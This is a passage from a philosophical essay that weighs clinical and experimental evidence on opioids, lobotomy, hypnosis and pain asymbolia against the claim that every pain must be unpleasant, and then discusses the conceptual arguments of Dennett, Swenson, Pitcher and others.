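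One could object to nearly all of this laboratory work on Beecher's own grounds. In a later paper in *Science*, Beecher argued that pains from very different diseases respond in a regular way to a given dose of a narcotic, while pain produced by the usual experimental methods does not. Melzack and Wall add that laboratory conditions can prevent the brain from doing what it normally does with a painful signal, so that the nervous system behaves like a "fixed-gain transmission line". A volunteer who knows that the heat will stop in five seconds has little fear for a drug to relieve.

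This objection helps Dennett less than it seems to. If opioids appear most effective in patients who have the most to fear, then relief from fear probably accounts for a good part of what patients report. That would explain why some hospital patients say the pain no longer bothers them at all, while volunteers mostly report a modest fall in unpleasantness.

### Nitrous oxide

The evidence on laughing gas is weaker. Dennett counts it among the drugs that leave people with a pain they do not mind, but he quotes no patients. His possible explanation is that the gas, unlike barbiturates, interferes with transmission between the thalamus and the cortex.

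Dennett also discusses a textbook's claim that in the first stage of general anaesthesia, while the patient is still conscious, pain has already disappeared and an incision feels like a blunt instrument moving across the skin. He is rightly suspicious, because surgeons seldom cut people in that state and the claim is presumably anecdotal. If the claim is true, the patient does not show reactive dissociation, because the sharpness has gone along with the awfulness and someone who feels a blunt instrument does not believe they are in pain. Dennett suggests that such patients may be hallucinating something harmless in place of the scalpel.

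### Opioids in the cingulate cortex of mice

Research on animals has begun to show where in the brain opioids might act on the unpleasantness of pain. Much of it concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere that neuroscientists associate with the emotional side of pain. For *Mimicking Opioid Analgesia in Cortical Pain Circuits* (2024), Corinna Oswell, Sophie Rogers and colleagues recorded from neurons there in mice with injured nerves. Morphine reduced behaviours that the researchers take as signs of unpleasantness, such as tending the sore paw, but did not change the animals' reflexes. A gene therapy that quieted the opioid-sensitive cells in this region gave much the same relief without the drug.

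These experiments in mice make it more plausible that an opioid can act on one part of pain and spare another. But mice can't report being in pain without minding it. Tending a paw is primarily evidence about the motivational component, so the researchers have to infer the unpleasantness from that behavior. We also can't tell from the experiments whether any unpleasantness remained.

### Lobotomy

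Surgeons first cut the connections of the frontal lobes to treat mental illness. Doctors who followed up the patients noticed that many of those with severe pain had changed their attitude to it and showed less emotion about it. Surgeons then began to operate to treat pain itself. Walter Freeman and James Watts, who did the most to spread the operation in the United States, held that it changed patients' attitude to pain more than their perception of it.

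One woman's record shows how hard such patients are to classify. The day after a bilateral lobotomy, she was apathetic and incontinent and showed no anxiety about her condition. When asked directly, she admitted that she was aware of pain, but she did not ask for sedatives. She was much the same when she left hospital sixteen days after the operation. At six weeks she was a little less apathetic but still spoke only when spoken to. She complained of nothing, and when asked about pain, she said she had none.

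In the first days she closely resembles Dennett's example, but by the sixth week she no longer does, because she has stopped saying that she is in pain. Even at the start, it is hard to know what her silence meant. Dennett mentions in a footnote that the philosopher Roger Trigg had considered whether lobotomised patients are too confused to know what they are answering, but Dennett sees no sign of massive confusion. Apathy seems a greater worry, because an apathetic person can understand a question about pain and answer it truthfully, yet still do nothing about a pain that feels dreadful. If lobotomised patients are apathetic in this way, the operation has damaged the motivational component of pain without reducing its unpleasantness.

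Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey (1968), in *Sensory, Motivational, and Central Control Determinants of Pain*, noted that lobotomised patients rarely complain about the severe pain of their illness but may complain loudly about a pinprick or a mild burn. They took this to show that the sensory component of pain survives the operation. It also seems to show that pain can still be unpleasant for these patients. Jerking an arm away might be a reflex, but a loud complaint is hard to explain unless the pinprick was unpleasant.

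So these patients could still find pain unpleasant after the operation. The difference between a pinprick and the pain of a tumour better explains what they seem to have lost. A pinprick hurts for a second and means nothing, while the pain of a tumour has gone on for months, will probably get worse, and reminds the patient of dying. The operation may have relieved the secondary distress that such thoughts cause. Someone who has stopped thinking about all this may well say that the pain no longer bothers them, though it is still unpleasant whenever they attend to it.

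The anatomy fits this reading. Dennett points out that lobotomy does not remove any of the old low path, which on his chart makes people averse to pain. It only cuts that path off from a rich source of input in the frontal lobes. A new injury should still feel unpleasant if the path is intact, while worry and anticipation should fade if the missing input normally carries them.

The *Time* magazine story *Attack on Pain* describes an operation with the opposite effect to lobotomy. Surgeons in Boston destroyed a small part of the thalamus in patients with severe pain, and all but two of them lost most of it. Yet the operation did not relieve the patients' anxiety, suffering and fear of death, which lobotomy was supposed to relieve. Distress that persists after most of the pain has gone can't consist in the unpleasantness of that pain. The magazine probably made the contrast neater than it was,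 but we would expect such a contrast if lobotomy acts mainly on secondary distress.

It is still possible that for some patients the pain of the illness lost its unpleasantness while new pains kept theirs. The older literature can't settle this, partly because its categories are too coarse. In *Toward a Theory of Pain*, Barber (1959) compared lobotomy, opiates, placebos and hypnosis as treatments for chronic pain. He divided the normal response to a harmful stimulus into the sensation of pain, discomfort, withdrawal movements and a measurable bodily change, such as a rise or fall in blood pressure. "Discomfort" here covers everything a patient might mind about a pain, from how unpleasant it feels at the time to dread of the coming night. So even a clear finding that lobotomy reduces discomfort would not show which part of it had changed.

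### Cingulotomy

Surgeons have largely abandoned lobotomy, but some still destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex, usually to treat pain that drugs no longer relieve in people dying of cancer. *Case report* (Allam, Larkin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 21-year-old man whose cancer had spread from his thigh to much of his body. He consistently rated his pain between 7 and 10 out of 10, despite daily opioids equivalent to more than 200 milligrams of oral morphine. A pump that delivered painkillers to his spine did not help enough either. The surgeons used a laser to heat and destroy tissue on each side of his brain, and said they aimed to dissociate the affective component of his pain from the sensory one.

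Within a few days he no longer needed intravenous opioids. Over the next weeks he rated his pain between 0 and 2, took part in music and physical therapy, and could talk with his family again. He died three weeks after the operation, after his disease had progressed further.

The treatment was remarkably successful, but it is weak evidence for a dissociation. If the surgery had removed only the affective component, we would expect him to keep reporting intense pain and to add that he did not mind it. Instead his ratings fell nearly to zero, and his doctor described him as "pain-free". He had only one scale to use, so he may have been rating how much he suffered, or the sensation itself may have faded. He was also still receiving opioids through the pump and by mouth. It is therefore doubtful whether he believed he was in pain at all, and if he did not, his case does not threaten the incorrigibility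 claim.

His emotions had also become flat, though he was grateful and, according to his doctor, happy. Allam and colleagues write that a patient's overall emotional life often dulls when the affective component of their pain is reduced. They cite an earlier series in which 4 of 14 patients were confused and mildly apathetic for one to four weeks after the operation. This makes a calm report about pain hard to interpret. The pain may no longer be unpleasant, or the patient may care less about unpleasant things in general.

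### Hypnosis

Hypnosis avoids some of these problems because a healthy person can receive the same stimulus with and without a suggestion, and needs no drug or brain lesion. The effect depends greatly on what the hypnotist suggests. Orne (1976), in *Mechanisms of Hypnotic Pain Control*, lists operations that surgeons have performed with hypnosis as the only anaesthetic, from removal of the appendix to open-heart surgery. But if the patients feel no pain during surgery and say so, these cases are not dissociations of pain.

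A hypnotist can instead suggest that the sensation will remain but no longer matter. In *The Hypnotic and Hypnotherapeutic Control of Severe Pain*, a clinician describes telling patients that no stimulus, however intense, could disturb them, and calls this the psychological equivalent of a lobotomy. He warns that the comparison is superficial and covers only how patients visibly react. One woman who gave birth to her first child this way supposedly felt the same sensation she otherwise would have, but it did not disturb or hurt her. The clinician puts the word "pain" in quotation marks when he describes what such patients feel, so he too seems unsure what to call it.

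Pierre Rainville, Gary Duncan and colleagues tested the idea in *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex* (1997). Hypnotised volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water (47°C) while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The hypnotist sometimes suggested that the pain would be more unpleasant and sometimes that it would be less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, but their ratings of intensity did not change significantly. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness, while activity stayed the same in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something touches the body.

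*Dissociation of Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain Using Hypnotic Modulation* (Rainville et al., 1999) compared hypnotic suggestions about the intensity of pain with suggestions about its unpleasantness. Volunteers held a hand in water at 45 to 47.5°C for a minute at a time and rated both. Suggestions about unpleasantness mainly changed the unpleasantness ratings, but suggestions about intensity changed both ratings. This asymmetry makes sense if pain is normally unpleasant because of how it feels. Weakening the sensation then makes it less unpleasant, but other means can reduce the unpleasantness without changing the sensation.

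People who have just been told that the water will bother them less may say that it does to please the hypnotist. The brain scans are some evidence against this, and so is a finding from the 1999 experiments that volunteers' heart rates rose more when they found the water more unpleasant, since heart rate is not easy to fake. Neither measure shows exactly what a person feels, and someone who relaxes on request may have a slower pulse whatever the water feels like. But together with the ratings, they make it likely that the suggestions changed how unpleasant the pain was.

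In the 1997 hypnosis experiment, volunteers who were told that the hot water would bother them less still rated it as clearly unpleasant. They also had little secondary distress to begin with, since they knew that the water would not harm them and that they could soon take their hand out. This is an advantage over the hospital cases, where relief from worry can be mistaken for a change in the pain itself.

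### Less unpleasant, or not unpleasant at all

Hypnosis gives the clearest evidence that unpleasantness can change while intensity stays nearly the same, and the volunteers plainly believed that the water hurt. But to show that pain can occur without being awful, we would need a person who reports intense pain and hardly any unpleasantness, and none of the controlled experiments on hypnosis or opioids shows this. Among the patients who took morphine, those with neurogenic pain come closest, but they too reported only a reduction in unpleasantness.

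The claim that nothing awful remains therefore rests on what patients on the wards said in their own words. Dennett is right that such reports are common and that it would be strange if so many people had misused an ordinary word. But people naturally say "I don't mind it" when a pain has gone from unbearable to tolerable, or when they have stopped being afraid of it. The doctors could have asked whether the pain was still unpleasant at all, but the classic reports seldom show that they did.

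The surgical cases are weaker evidence. Lobotomised patients who protest at a pinprick can still find pain unpleasant, and the man who had the cingulotomy may not have believed he was in pain.

"Awful" is a strong word, and a pain can stop being awful long before it stops being unpleasant. Morphine surely produces pains that are not awful in this sense, but so does a paper cut, so we don't need cases involving drugs or operations to show that such pains exist.

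## Pain asymbolia and the opposite dissociation

People with pain asymbolia may report intense pain but find it hardly unpleasant. The evidence from morphine and surgery includes no one who clearly does this. Neurologists have reported very few people with pain asymbolia. The best known is Anna H., a woman in Vienna whose case gave the condition its name.

### Anna H.

Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman, apparently had a stroke in August 1927. Like many stroke patients, she had aphasia, a disorder of language, and apraxia, which makes it hard to carry out purposeful movements. But when doctors at the university clinic did a routine test of her reactions to pain, she behaved very oddly. Jahn and Steinberg (2020), in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*, retell the case from reports that the psychiatrist Paul Schilder and his student Erwin Stengel published between 1928 and 1930.

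The doctors pricked, struck and pinched her on the arms, legs, belly, face and tongue. They poured cold water over her limbs and held an open flame to her finger. Sometimes she stayed perfectly calm. At other times she drew the limb back a little or rubbed the spot as if it itched, and an arm or leg would twitch after very strong stimuli. She never turned away or tried to escape, and she stayed friendly to the doctors.

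She plainly noticed what the doctors were doing. Once she lifted her skirt to show them a place on her thigh that they had already pricked, and invited them to go ahead. She also injured herself with a needle and with tweezers, and seemed fascinated by doing so. When the doctors asked whether it hurt, she said yes. Her other remarks included "Ow, that did me good!" and "Thank you, that was quite good, it hurt me so much!"

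Her indifference extended beyond pain. A shrill whistle beside her ear did not seem to bother her, and neither did a magnesium wire burning brightly in front of her eyes. She was equally unmoved when the doctors threatened her with a knife and a hammer.

Schilder and Stengel concluded that the stroke had left the raw material of perception intact and damaged a higher stage of perceiving pain. They did not think she had simply lost feeling, because she noticed the stimuli and her indifference extended to her whole body, whereas a stroke in one half of the brain typically dulls feeling only on the opposite side. Her trouble shifting attention did not seem to explain the indifference either, because it improved while the indifference remained, and she had often been attending to the needle anyway.

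*Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) explains the name that Schilder and Stengel chose. German-speaking neurologists used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect words, and later sensations, with their meaning. A patient with asymbolia for pain would therefore feel the pain but not understand what it meant.

Anna H. died three months after her stroke. The autopsy found an older area of damage in the left frontal lobe, which Schilder thought irrelevant, and another in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. The second area included part of the supramarginal gyrus, where he had expected to find the damage, and Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding speech.

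The case is very good evidence that someone can lose the motivational component of pain, because she held out her leg for another pinprick, which people with a working urge to protect themselves do not do. It is less clear that the pain had stopped being unpleasant. Her heart rate and pupils did not change as they normally do when someone is hurt, which suggests it had. But her face changed much as it would in ordinary pain, and she said it hurt.

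Anna H.'s aphasia makes her words hard to rely on. Exclamations and polite phrases often survive when the rest of a person's speech breaks down, so her "ow" and "thank you" may be weak evidence of what she believed. She probably believed that she was in pain, as Dennett's argument requires, but she was less able to describe her experience than most patients on morphine are.

### More patients

By 1930 Schilder and Stengel had collected eleven cases from Vienna and Bellevue Hospital in New York. The causes included strokes, tumours, syphilis and head injuries. One patient, a woman of 44, had had surgery for a tumour in the left parietal lobe. When someone pricked her finger, she complained of pain but smiled and held out her other fingers to the needle.

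Schilder thought she might have mixed feelings about the pain or paradoxically enjoy it. An enjoyable pain would refute the awfulness claim just as a neutral one would, but mixed feelings could still include some unpleasantness.

He came to regard the condition as typical and frequent. Jahn and Steinberg point out that standard neurology textbooks now hardly mention it. They wonder whether Anna H. impressed him so much that he saw in later patients what he wanted to see. But they think it equally possible that doctors overlook the condition because they have never heard of it.

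The next important series came almost sixty years later, when Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) described six patients in *Asymbolia for pain*. All had damage on one side of the brain, five from strokes and one from bleeding after an injury. None had a basic loss of sensation. They did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions were missing or inappropriate. They also failed to react normally to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about these deficits and unable to learn to protect themselves.

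*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) reports that all six patients could still recognise a stimulus as painful. This is important because a patient who calmly lets someone prick them might not feel any pain.

In all six patients, the damage included the insula, a region of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had disconnected the sensory areas of the cortex from the limbic system, so that the patients could identify a burn as painful but the information no longer reached the parts of the brain that make people care about it. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed much the same explanation in 1965.

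This explanation does not obviously fit Dennett's chart. In the chart, the old low path gets its own signals from the spinal cord, so it should be able to make a burn aversive without the cortex. If the explanation is right, aversion to pain depends more on the cortex than the chart suggests.

### Why asymbolia suits Dennett's argument

Philosophers know about asymbolia largely because of Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, which made it the central example. Grahek held that asymbolia is the only clear case of pain without unpleasantness. In his view, patients who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy have mostly stopped caring about what their pain means for them, but they can still dislike the pain itself.

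The lobotomised patients who complained loudly about a pinprick support him, and so does similar evidence from cingulotomy. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) found only two studies that had measured responses to painful heat or cold after cingulotomy. In both, the patient rated the stimulus as more intense and more unpleasant than before surgery.

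Asymbolia is harder to explain as relief from secondary distress. A person who had merely stopped worrying about the future would still snatch their finger out of a flame, because the flame hurts now. Anna H. did not, and she had no long illness that she could have stopped worrying about when the doctors pinched her.

The patients also had not taken a drug that might cloud their judgment. Klein and Duval call morphine a "tricky case" because strong opiates tend to make introspection less accurate. They think Grahek argued convincingly that people with asymbolia feel pain and recognise it as pain. If so, and if these patients do not find the pain unpleasant, they are the kind of case Dennett's argument requires.

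However, most of Schilder's patients had aphasia, which can distort what someone reports just as a drug can. Grahek's example avoids the ambiguity between unpleasantness and worry, but the patients' reports may still be unreliable.

### How good the evidence is

Bergeron and colleagues count only about 30 reported cases in nearly a century. The damage often covers the insula and several neighbouring parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, so it is hard to tell which part causes asymbolia. One of the six patients from 1988 had a small stroke confined to the back of the insula and the parietal operculum, the fold of cortex that covers it. This is the best evidence that damage there is enough to cause asymbolia, but it comes from one patient.

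Feinstein and colleagues point out that the 1988 patients were tested soon after the damage, when the effects of a stroke are often still changing. They add that no study has replicated the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula. In other patients, such damage has raised the threshold for pain, made them more sensitive to it, or caused it. One man whose pain was caused this way killed himself to end it. Bergeron and colleagues describe five people left with chronic pain after strokes that affected the back of the insula and the inner part of the operculum. The patient with the small stroke had damage in almost the same place, so damage there doesn't always produce asymbolia.

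The patients may still have had the condition, since doctors can describe a patient's behaviour correctly and be wrong about which damage caused it. But because the condition is only weakly linked to any one part of the brain, we have one less reason to think that the thirty or so patients all had the same disorder.

Other conditions can also easily be mistaken for asymbolia. In 1955 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* introduced the term to its readers with the story of an eight-year-old boy who held up his bleeding hand and asked his father whether it hurt. Jahn and Steinberg think that the magazine was probably wrong and that the boy had been born unable to feel pain. If they are right, his case doesn't support Dennett's argument, because the boy didn't believe that he was in pain.

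Some philosophers therefore suspect that others have given asymbolia too much weight. Klein and Duval cite papers by Coninx and Park as examples of this suspicion, and contrast them with writers who think milder forms of the condition may be fairly common.

### A man who lost the insula and still suffered

If unpleasantness depended on the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, someone who had lost both should find pain much less unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues tested this in a man they call Roger. A brain infection at age 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, a structure important for fear and other emotions. He was 55 when they tested him. He had severe amnesia, but his intelligence, language and attention were normal.

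Roger put one hand in water at 0°C on four days. Each time he first put it in warm water, and a curtain kept him from seeing which tank he was using. He rated the intensity of the pain on two of the days and its unpleasantness on the other two. The researchers explained the difference by comparing a radio's loudness with how much the sound bothers the listener. They repeated the rating instructions every thirty seconds because of his amnesia.

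His ratings of the cold water peaked at 10 out of 10 in three of the four tests and at 8.7 in the fourth. He rated the warm water at or near zero. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He shouted far more than people normally do in this test, and at one point said, "I want it out!" His heart rate rose, and an expert who did not know which tank he was using saw signs of pain in his face only during the cold tests.

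Roger could also explain how a pain might fail to bother someone. He was diabetic and gave the example of pricking his finger for a blood test, which was painful but something he had to do. He evidently understood the distinction the ratings were meant to capture, and he still rated the cold water as extremely unpleasant.

So people can find pain extremely unpleasant without most of the brain regions that researchers usually associate with its unpleasantness. In the hypnosis experiment by Rainville and colleagues, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with how unpleasant the volunteers found the hot water. Roger's case makes it unlikely that the unpleasantness is simply that activity. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that these regions may instead help regulate pain, which would explain why Roger's reactions were so strong.

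The infection had happened 27 years before, and other parts of his brain may have taken over for the lost regions. Feinstein and colleagues accept this, but reply that the lost regions would still not be necessary for pain to be unpleasant. That seems right, although losing them might still abolish the unpleasantness for the first few weeks. The comparison with the healthy men is also rough, because they were much younger than he was.

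Roger's case makes it unsafe to infer from damage to someone's insula that their pain is not unpleasant, so we have to rely on what the patients do and say. His case does not show that Anna H. found the flame unpleasant. The disease had spared his left secondary somatosensory cortex, which lies close to the area that her stroke had damaged, and this may be why they reacted so differently.

### Indifferent to pain, or to the body

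The patients' lack of reaction to knives and loud noises suggests another explanation. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that they have lost the ability to care about their bodies, so pain no longer moves them, although the pain itself has not changed. Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, builds on this by arguing that the pain does not feel like their own, much as people with depersonalisation feel detached from their experiences in general.

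On Grahek's reading, the pain has lost one of its components. If Klein is right, it has not lost any, and the case is not evidence that pain is made of separable parts. The case still counts against the awfulness claim, because the patient has a pain that is not awful to them. The detachment Gerrans describes makes even this less clear, because a patient might believe there is a pain in their arm without quite believing "I am in pain". Dennett's argument would then not apply to them.

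The evidence for detachment is weaker than the evidence for a general indifference to danger. Gerrans quotes people whose experiences seemed to belong to somebody else, but they had depersonalisation, not asymbolia. Anna H. said that the pain had hurt *her*. Klein and Duval quote a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet who spoke of "a pain that did not reach the soul" and did not know whether he or she was suffering. But this patient still felt an urge to withdraw the arm, which hardly fits Anna H., who offered her thigh to the needle.

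The anatomy also raises a difficulty. Researchers link depersonalisation with reduced activity at the front of the insula, and asymbolia with damage at the back. Gerrans (2020) attributed asymbolia to the front as well. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans 2024) instead proposes that damage at the back keeps the brain from treating signals of injury as signals about oneself, so the front never processes why they matter. But Roger had lost nearly all of both parts and still suffered. Gerrans thinks that Roger may keep the behaviour of someone in pain without the normal feeling, and notes that he does not learn to anticipate painful stimuli. Roger's severe amnesia and missing amygdala might explain that failure anyway. He also rated the water as extremely unpleasant, and the simpler explanation is that it felt that way to him.

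Klein's suggestion about bodily care does not depend on these details. Still, the patients may ignore both threats and pain only because a stroke damaged two neighbouring systems. For this reason, Klein and Duval acknowledge, neuropsychologists distrust inferences from symptoms that occur together. Some patients with aphasia may also not have understood the verbal threats.

### Unpleasantness without the sensation

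If asymbolia removes the unpleasantness of pain and leaves the sensation, the reverse may also be possible. Ploner et al. (1999), in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*, describe a 57-year-old man who had a stroke in the part of the right hemisphere that registers touch on the left side of the body. When they stimulated the skin of his left hand with a laser, he felt something unpleasant, but he couldn't say what it was like or exactly where it was.

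This fits Dennett's chart well. The stroke had damaged the new high path, while the old low path could still make the stimulus aversive.

It is less clear that the man was in pain. The title of the report calls what he felt "pain affect", and the laser would normally hurt. But nausea and loud screeches are unpleasant too. If someone can say only that a feeling is unpleasant and somewhere on the left, we have little reason to call it pain, apart from knowing what caused it. If we hesitate to call it pain, we seem to expect pain to have some sensory quality as well as being unpleasant.

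Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), in *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, describe a different condition as the inverse of asymbolia. Four people with epilepsy behaved as if in pain during seizures but did not report pain, although they were fully alert. They are more like the reverse of Dennett's patients on curare, who were in pain but could not show it, than the reverse of people with asymbolia. Their seizures show that pain behaviour can occur without reported pain, but not that unpleasantness can occur without it.

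In a double dissociation, one patient keeps the first of two abilities without the second, and another shows the reverse. This is stronger evidence that the abilities are separate than a single case would be. The man tested with a laser lost most of the sensation of pain but kept the unpleasantness. His case makes it unlikely that asymbolia occurs just because finding pain unpleasant is more demanding than sensing it, so that brain damage tends to disrupt it first. But this argument works only if both patients have been correctly described, and even then a double dissociation in the brain would not settle what the word "pain" requires.

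If Anna H. believed that she was in pain but felt nothing awful, her case alone is enough for Dennett's argument, however unusual she was, though it cannot show how common such a state is or how pain normally works. The main doubt is whether that description is true of her. One patient who could speak normally and rated a burn as intensely painful but not at all unpleasant would do more to remove this doubt than thirty more patients with aphasia.

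## Whether pain must be awful

A pain can stop being awful and still be unpleasant, so the awfulness claim needs a more exact statement before anyone can test it. It could mean any of these:

- Necessarily, every pain is awful.
- Necessarily, every pain is at least slightly unpleasant.
- Pains are normally unpleasant.

Dennett's derivation needs a claim without exceptions, which rules out the last of these. It works with either "awful" or "at least slightly unpleasant", as long as the description of the patient uses the same term. Let B, P and A be the same statements as before, and let U be the statement that the patient is undergoing something at least slightly unpleasant. If the claim is that every pain is awful, □(P → A), Dennett needs someone who believes that they are in pain while nothing awful is happening to them, and many patients on morphine are candidates. If the claim is that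 every pain is at least slightly unpleasant, □(P → U), he needs it to be possible for someone to believe that they are in pain while undergoing nothing even slightly unpleasant, ◇(B ∧ ¬U).

The claim that pain must be awful is hard to believe, though patients who are exceptions to it are easy to find. It is much more plausible that pain must be at least slightly unpleasant, but then Dennett has hardly any real patients to point to, perhaps only a few with asymbolia, and otherwise only the possibility of one. He can't use "unpleasant" to make the claim plausible and then switch to "awful" when he describes the patients.

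### A pain that does not hurt

Someone who says "I have a pain in my knee, but it doesn't hurt" seems to contradict themselves. Doctors ask "Does it hurt?" and "Are you in pain?" more or less interchangeably. If hurting is a way of being unpleasant, then every pain is unpleasant, and anyone who understands the word "pain" knows this.

But people use "hurt" in more than one way. Adam Swenson, in *Pain's Evils* (2009), describes an imaginary woman, Meena, who orders the spiciest dishes in Korean restaurants. She readily admits that the food makes her mouth hurt, and she enjoys that burning. If we use "hurt" as she does, every pain may well hurt, but hurting need not be unpleasant. Swenson also quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who writes that "Pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it." Hurting in her sense is unpleasant, but then it makes sense to talk about a pain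 that doesn't hurt, so neither sense lets us conclude that every pain is unpleasant.

The sentence about the knee may also sound wrong only because what it describes rarely happens. "A silent explosion" sounds wrong too, though an explosion in empty space would make no sound.

### Why pain matters morally

The role of pain in moral thought provides a better argument for the awfulness claim. We think that causing pain needs a justification, and that a person in pain has a reason to make it stop. Neither would seem true of a pain that was entirely neutral.

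David Bain argues in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012) that a theory of unpleasant pain has to explain how it gives people reasons, as well as how it motivates them. But his claim is only about *unpleasant* pain. Suppose a patient on morphine has a burning sensation that is not unpleasant. A nurse might still want to treat the burn, but would have little reason to hurry with another dose. This suggests that the reasons come from the unpleasantness, and that we connect them with pain because pains are nearly always unpleasant. "Relieve pain" can still be a good moral rule even if it has a few exceptions.

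*Bad by Nature* connects pain and badness more tightly, treating pains as bodily episodes that are by nature bad in some way. It also drops the common assumption that pains are essentially conscious. But if a pain need not be conscious, it could be bad without the person experiencing anything awful. That kind of badness can't support Dennett's derivation, which is about what the person experiences.

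### Dislike as a separate state

In *Pain and Emotion* (1970), Roger Trigg allowed that a person could have an intense pain without disliking it. According to Dennett, Trigg sharply distinguished the intensity of a pain from how strongly the person dislikes it. If "intense" just meant "strongly disliked", an intense pain that the person did not dislike would be a contradiction. The distinction makes the description consistent, but an opponent can still say that the state it describes is not a pain.

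Richard Hall (1989), in *Are pains necessarily unpleasant?*, says that pain sensations are the sensations that accompany certain perceptions of bodily damage, namely those that nociceptors (the nerve endings that respond to harmful stimuli) produce. On his view, the unpleasantness of pain is a separate state of dislike rather than a quality of the sensations. Learning or evolution has probably attached this dislike to the sensations, so they could occur without it.

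This explains why pain is reliably unpleasant without implying that it must be. However, Hall identifies the sensations by their source, and someone could reply that a sensation from nociceptors counts as a pain only if it is unpleasant. The IASP took this view of pricking in its old note.

R. M. Hare (1964) thought "pain" couldn't simply be our name for any sensation we dislike, because we would then have to call itches, sweltering heat and the feeling of scraping our fingernails down a blackboard pains. He seems right, and this helps Hall, since the word must pick out something besides dislike. But dislike may still be necessary for pain, just as being unmarried is necessary but not sufficient for being a bachelor.

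In another example, which Swenson quotes, Hare imagines diving into cold water repeatedly until he no longer minds it, although it feels as cold as ever. Nobody would conclude that he had stopped feeling cold. But the comparison is weak because nobody thought cold had to be unpleasant, whereas people disagree about whether pain must be.

### Pitcher's debate

George Pitcher's *The awfulness of pain* (1970) presents the disagreement as a debate between an "Affirmativist", who holds that all pains are unpleasant, and a "Negativist", who denies it. Pitcher judged the debate a draw, and Dennett accepts that verdict.

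Such a debate could go on forever because neither side has to give way. Suppose the Negativist brings up Meena's burning mouth. The Affirmativist can answer that the burning is unpleasant but she enjoys the meal as a whole, or that what she feels isn't really pain. The Negativist can reply that both answers come from the Affirmativist's theory, not from anything Meena tells us.

But a draw doesn't obviously help Dennett. There may be no winner because the ordinary concept doesn't settle such cases, much as the meaning of "bald" doesn't settle how many hairs a man may have. In that case the awfulness claim is not part of the concept, and the derivation lacks one of its premises. Dennett instead takes the draw to show a conflict within the concept, because common intuitions and ways of speaking support both sides. But people who are inclined to agree with both sides about an odd case may just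 not know what to say about it.

### Twinges, burning muscles and forgotten headaches

Mild pains refute the claim that every pain is awful. In a footnote, Dennett mentions the dolorimeter, an instrument for finding the lowest intensity at which a person considers a sensation painful. The person judges a sensation just above that level to be a pain, but it is hardly awful. It may still be slightly unpleasant, so mild pains don't refute the more modest claim that every pain is at least slightly unpleasant. A child who keeps pushing at a loose tooth with their tongue might be a counterexample to that claim, but the child may find the ache both slightly unpleasant and interesting.

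Pains that people seek out are a harder test. Swenson's main example is Kylie, a weightlifter who enjoys the burning in her muscles. She does not merely tolerate it to get stronger arms, or like it as a sign that she has nearly finished a set. Swenson imagines a drug that removes the burn and changes nothing else about the workout. Kylie's training partner is delighted with it, but Kylie enjoys her workout less and would not take the drug again. On another day, she slips on the way to the gym, tears a muscle slightly, and curses a sensation that feels exactly like the burn. On a third, she hates the burn while carrying a friend's couch upstairs, until it occurs to her that this is just another form of weightlifting and she starts to like it.

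If the sensation is the same throughout, it cannot be unpleasant in itself. Swenson assumes that the sensation can stay the same, and he uses the couch example to make this easier to accept, since so little changes in Kylie's arms from one stair to the next. Someone who thinks that all pains are unpleasant will deny that the sensation is the same, because unpleasantness may be part of how a sensation feels. Who is right depends on what unpleasantness is.

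Alternatively, Kylie may still find the burn unpleasant but enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy frightening films. Another of Swenson's characters, Melissa the masochist, enjoys certain pains but does not claim that they are pleasurable. If she finds them unpleasant and wants them partly for that reason, masochism is compatible with the claim that every pain is at least slightly unpleasant.

Swenson's view differs from the one his examples seem to support. He takes a pain to consist of a painful sensation and the person's reaction to it, and he says in a footnote that his account will lead to the conclusion that not everything that hurts is a pain. Kylie's burn could then hurt without being a pain, which is one answer Pitcher's Affirmativist could give.

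Pains that people are too absorbed to mind are weaker evidence that pain need not be unpleasant. Someone with a headache goes to see a film, forgets about the headache, and notices it again in the foyer. They may have had a pain for two hours that was not unpleasant, or the pain may have stopped for a while, or it may have continued at the edge of their attention and been faintly unpleasant. They can't easily check, because attending to the headache would end the absorption.

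### Not minding an unpleasant pain

Minding is an attitude toward a pain, whereas unpleasantness is part of what the experience is like. A person getting vaccinated may find the jab unpleasant but not mind it at all, while a person who feels a barely unpleasant twinge in the chest may mind it very much. So even if people do not mind many pains, it does not follow that any pain is free of unpleasantness.

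An article in The Philosophers' Magazine similarly defends common sense against the lobotomy reports by suggesting that the operation arguably removes only the anxiety that a pain causes.

Swenson would distinguish the pain from the anxiety less sharply. He imagines slamming a finger in a drawer on an ordinary day and again on a day when he is already anxious and irritable. The sensation is the same, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the pain is bad to degree 12 on the ordinary day and 20 on the bad one. For Swenson, the anxiety and irritation are part of the second pain. Similarly, a cancer patient's headache may be much worse than someone else's because it reminds her of death. If he is right, an operation that removes a patient's fear changes the pain itself, not just what the patient thinks about it. But a pain that drops from 20 to 12 is still bad, so on his view too, "I don't mind it" does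 not imply "it isn't unpleasant".

### Lewis's madman

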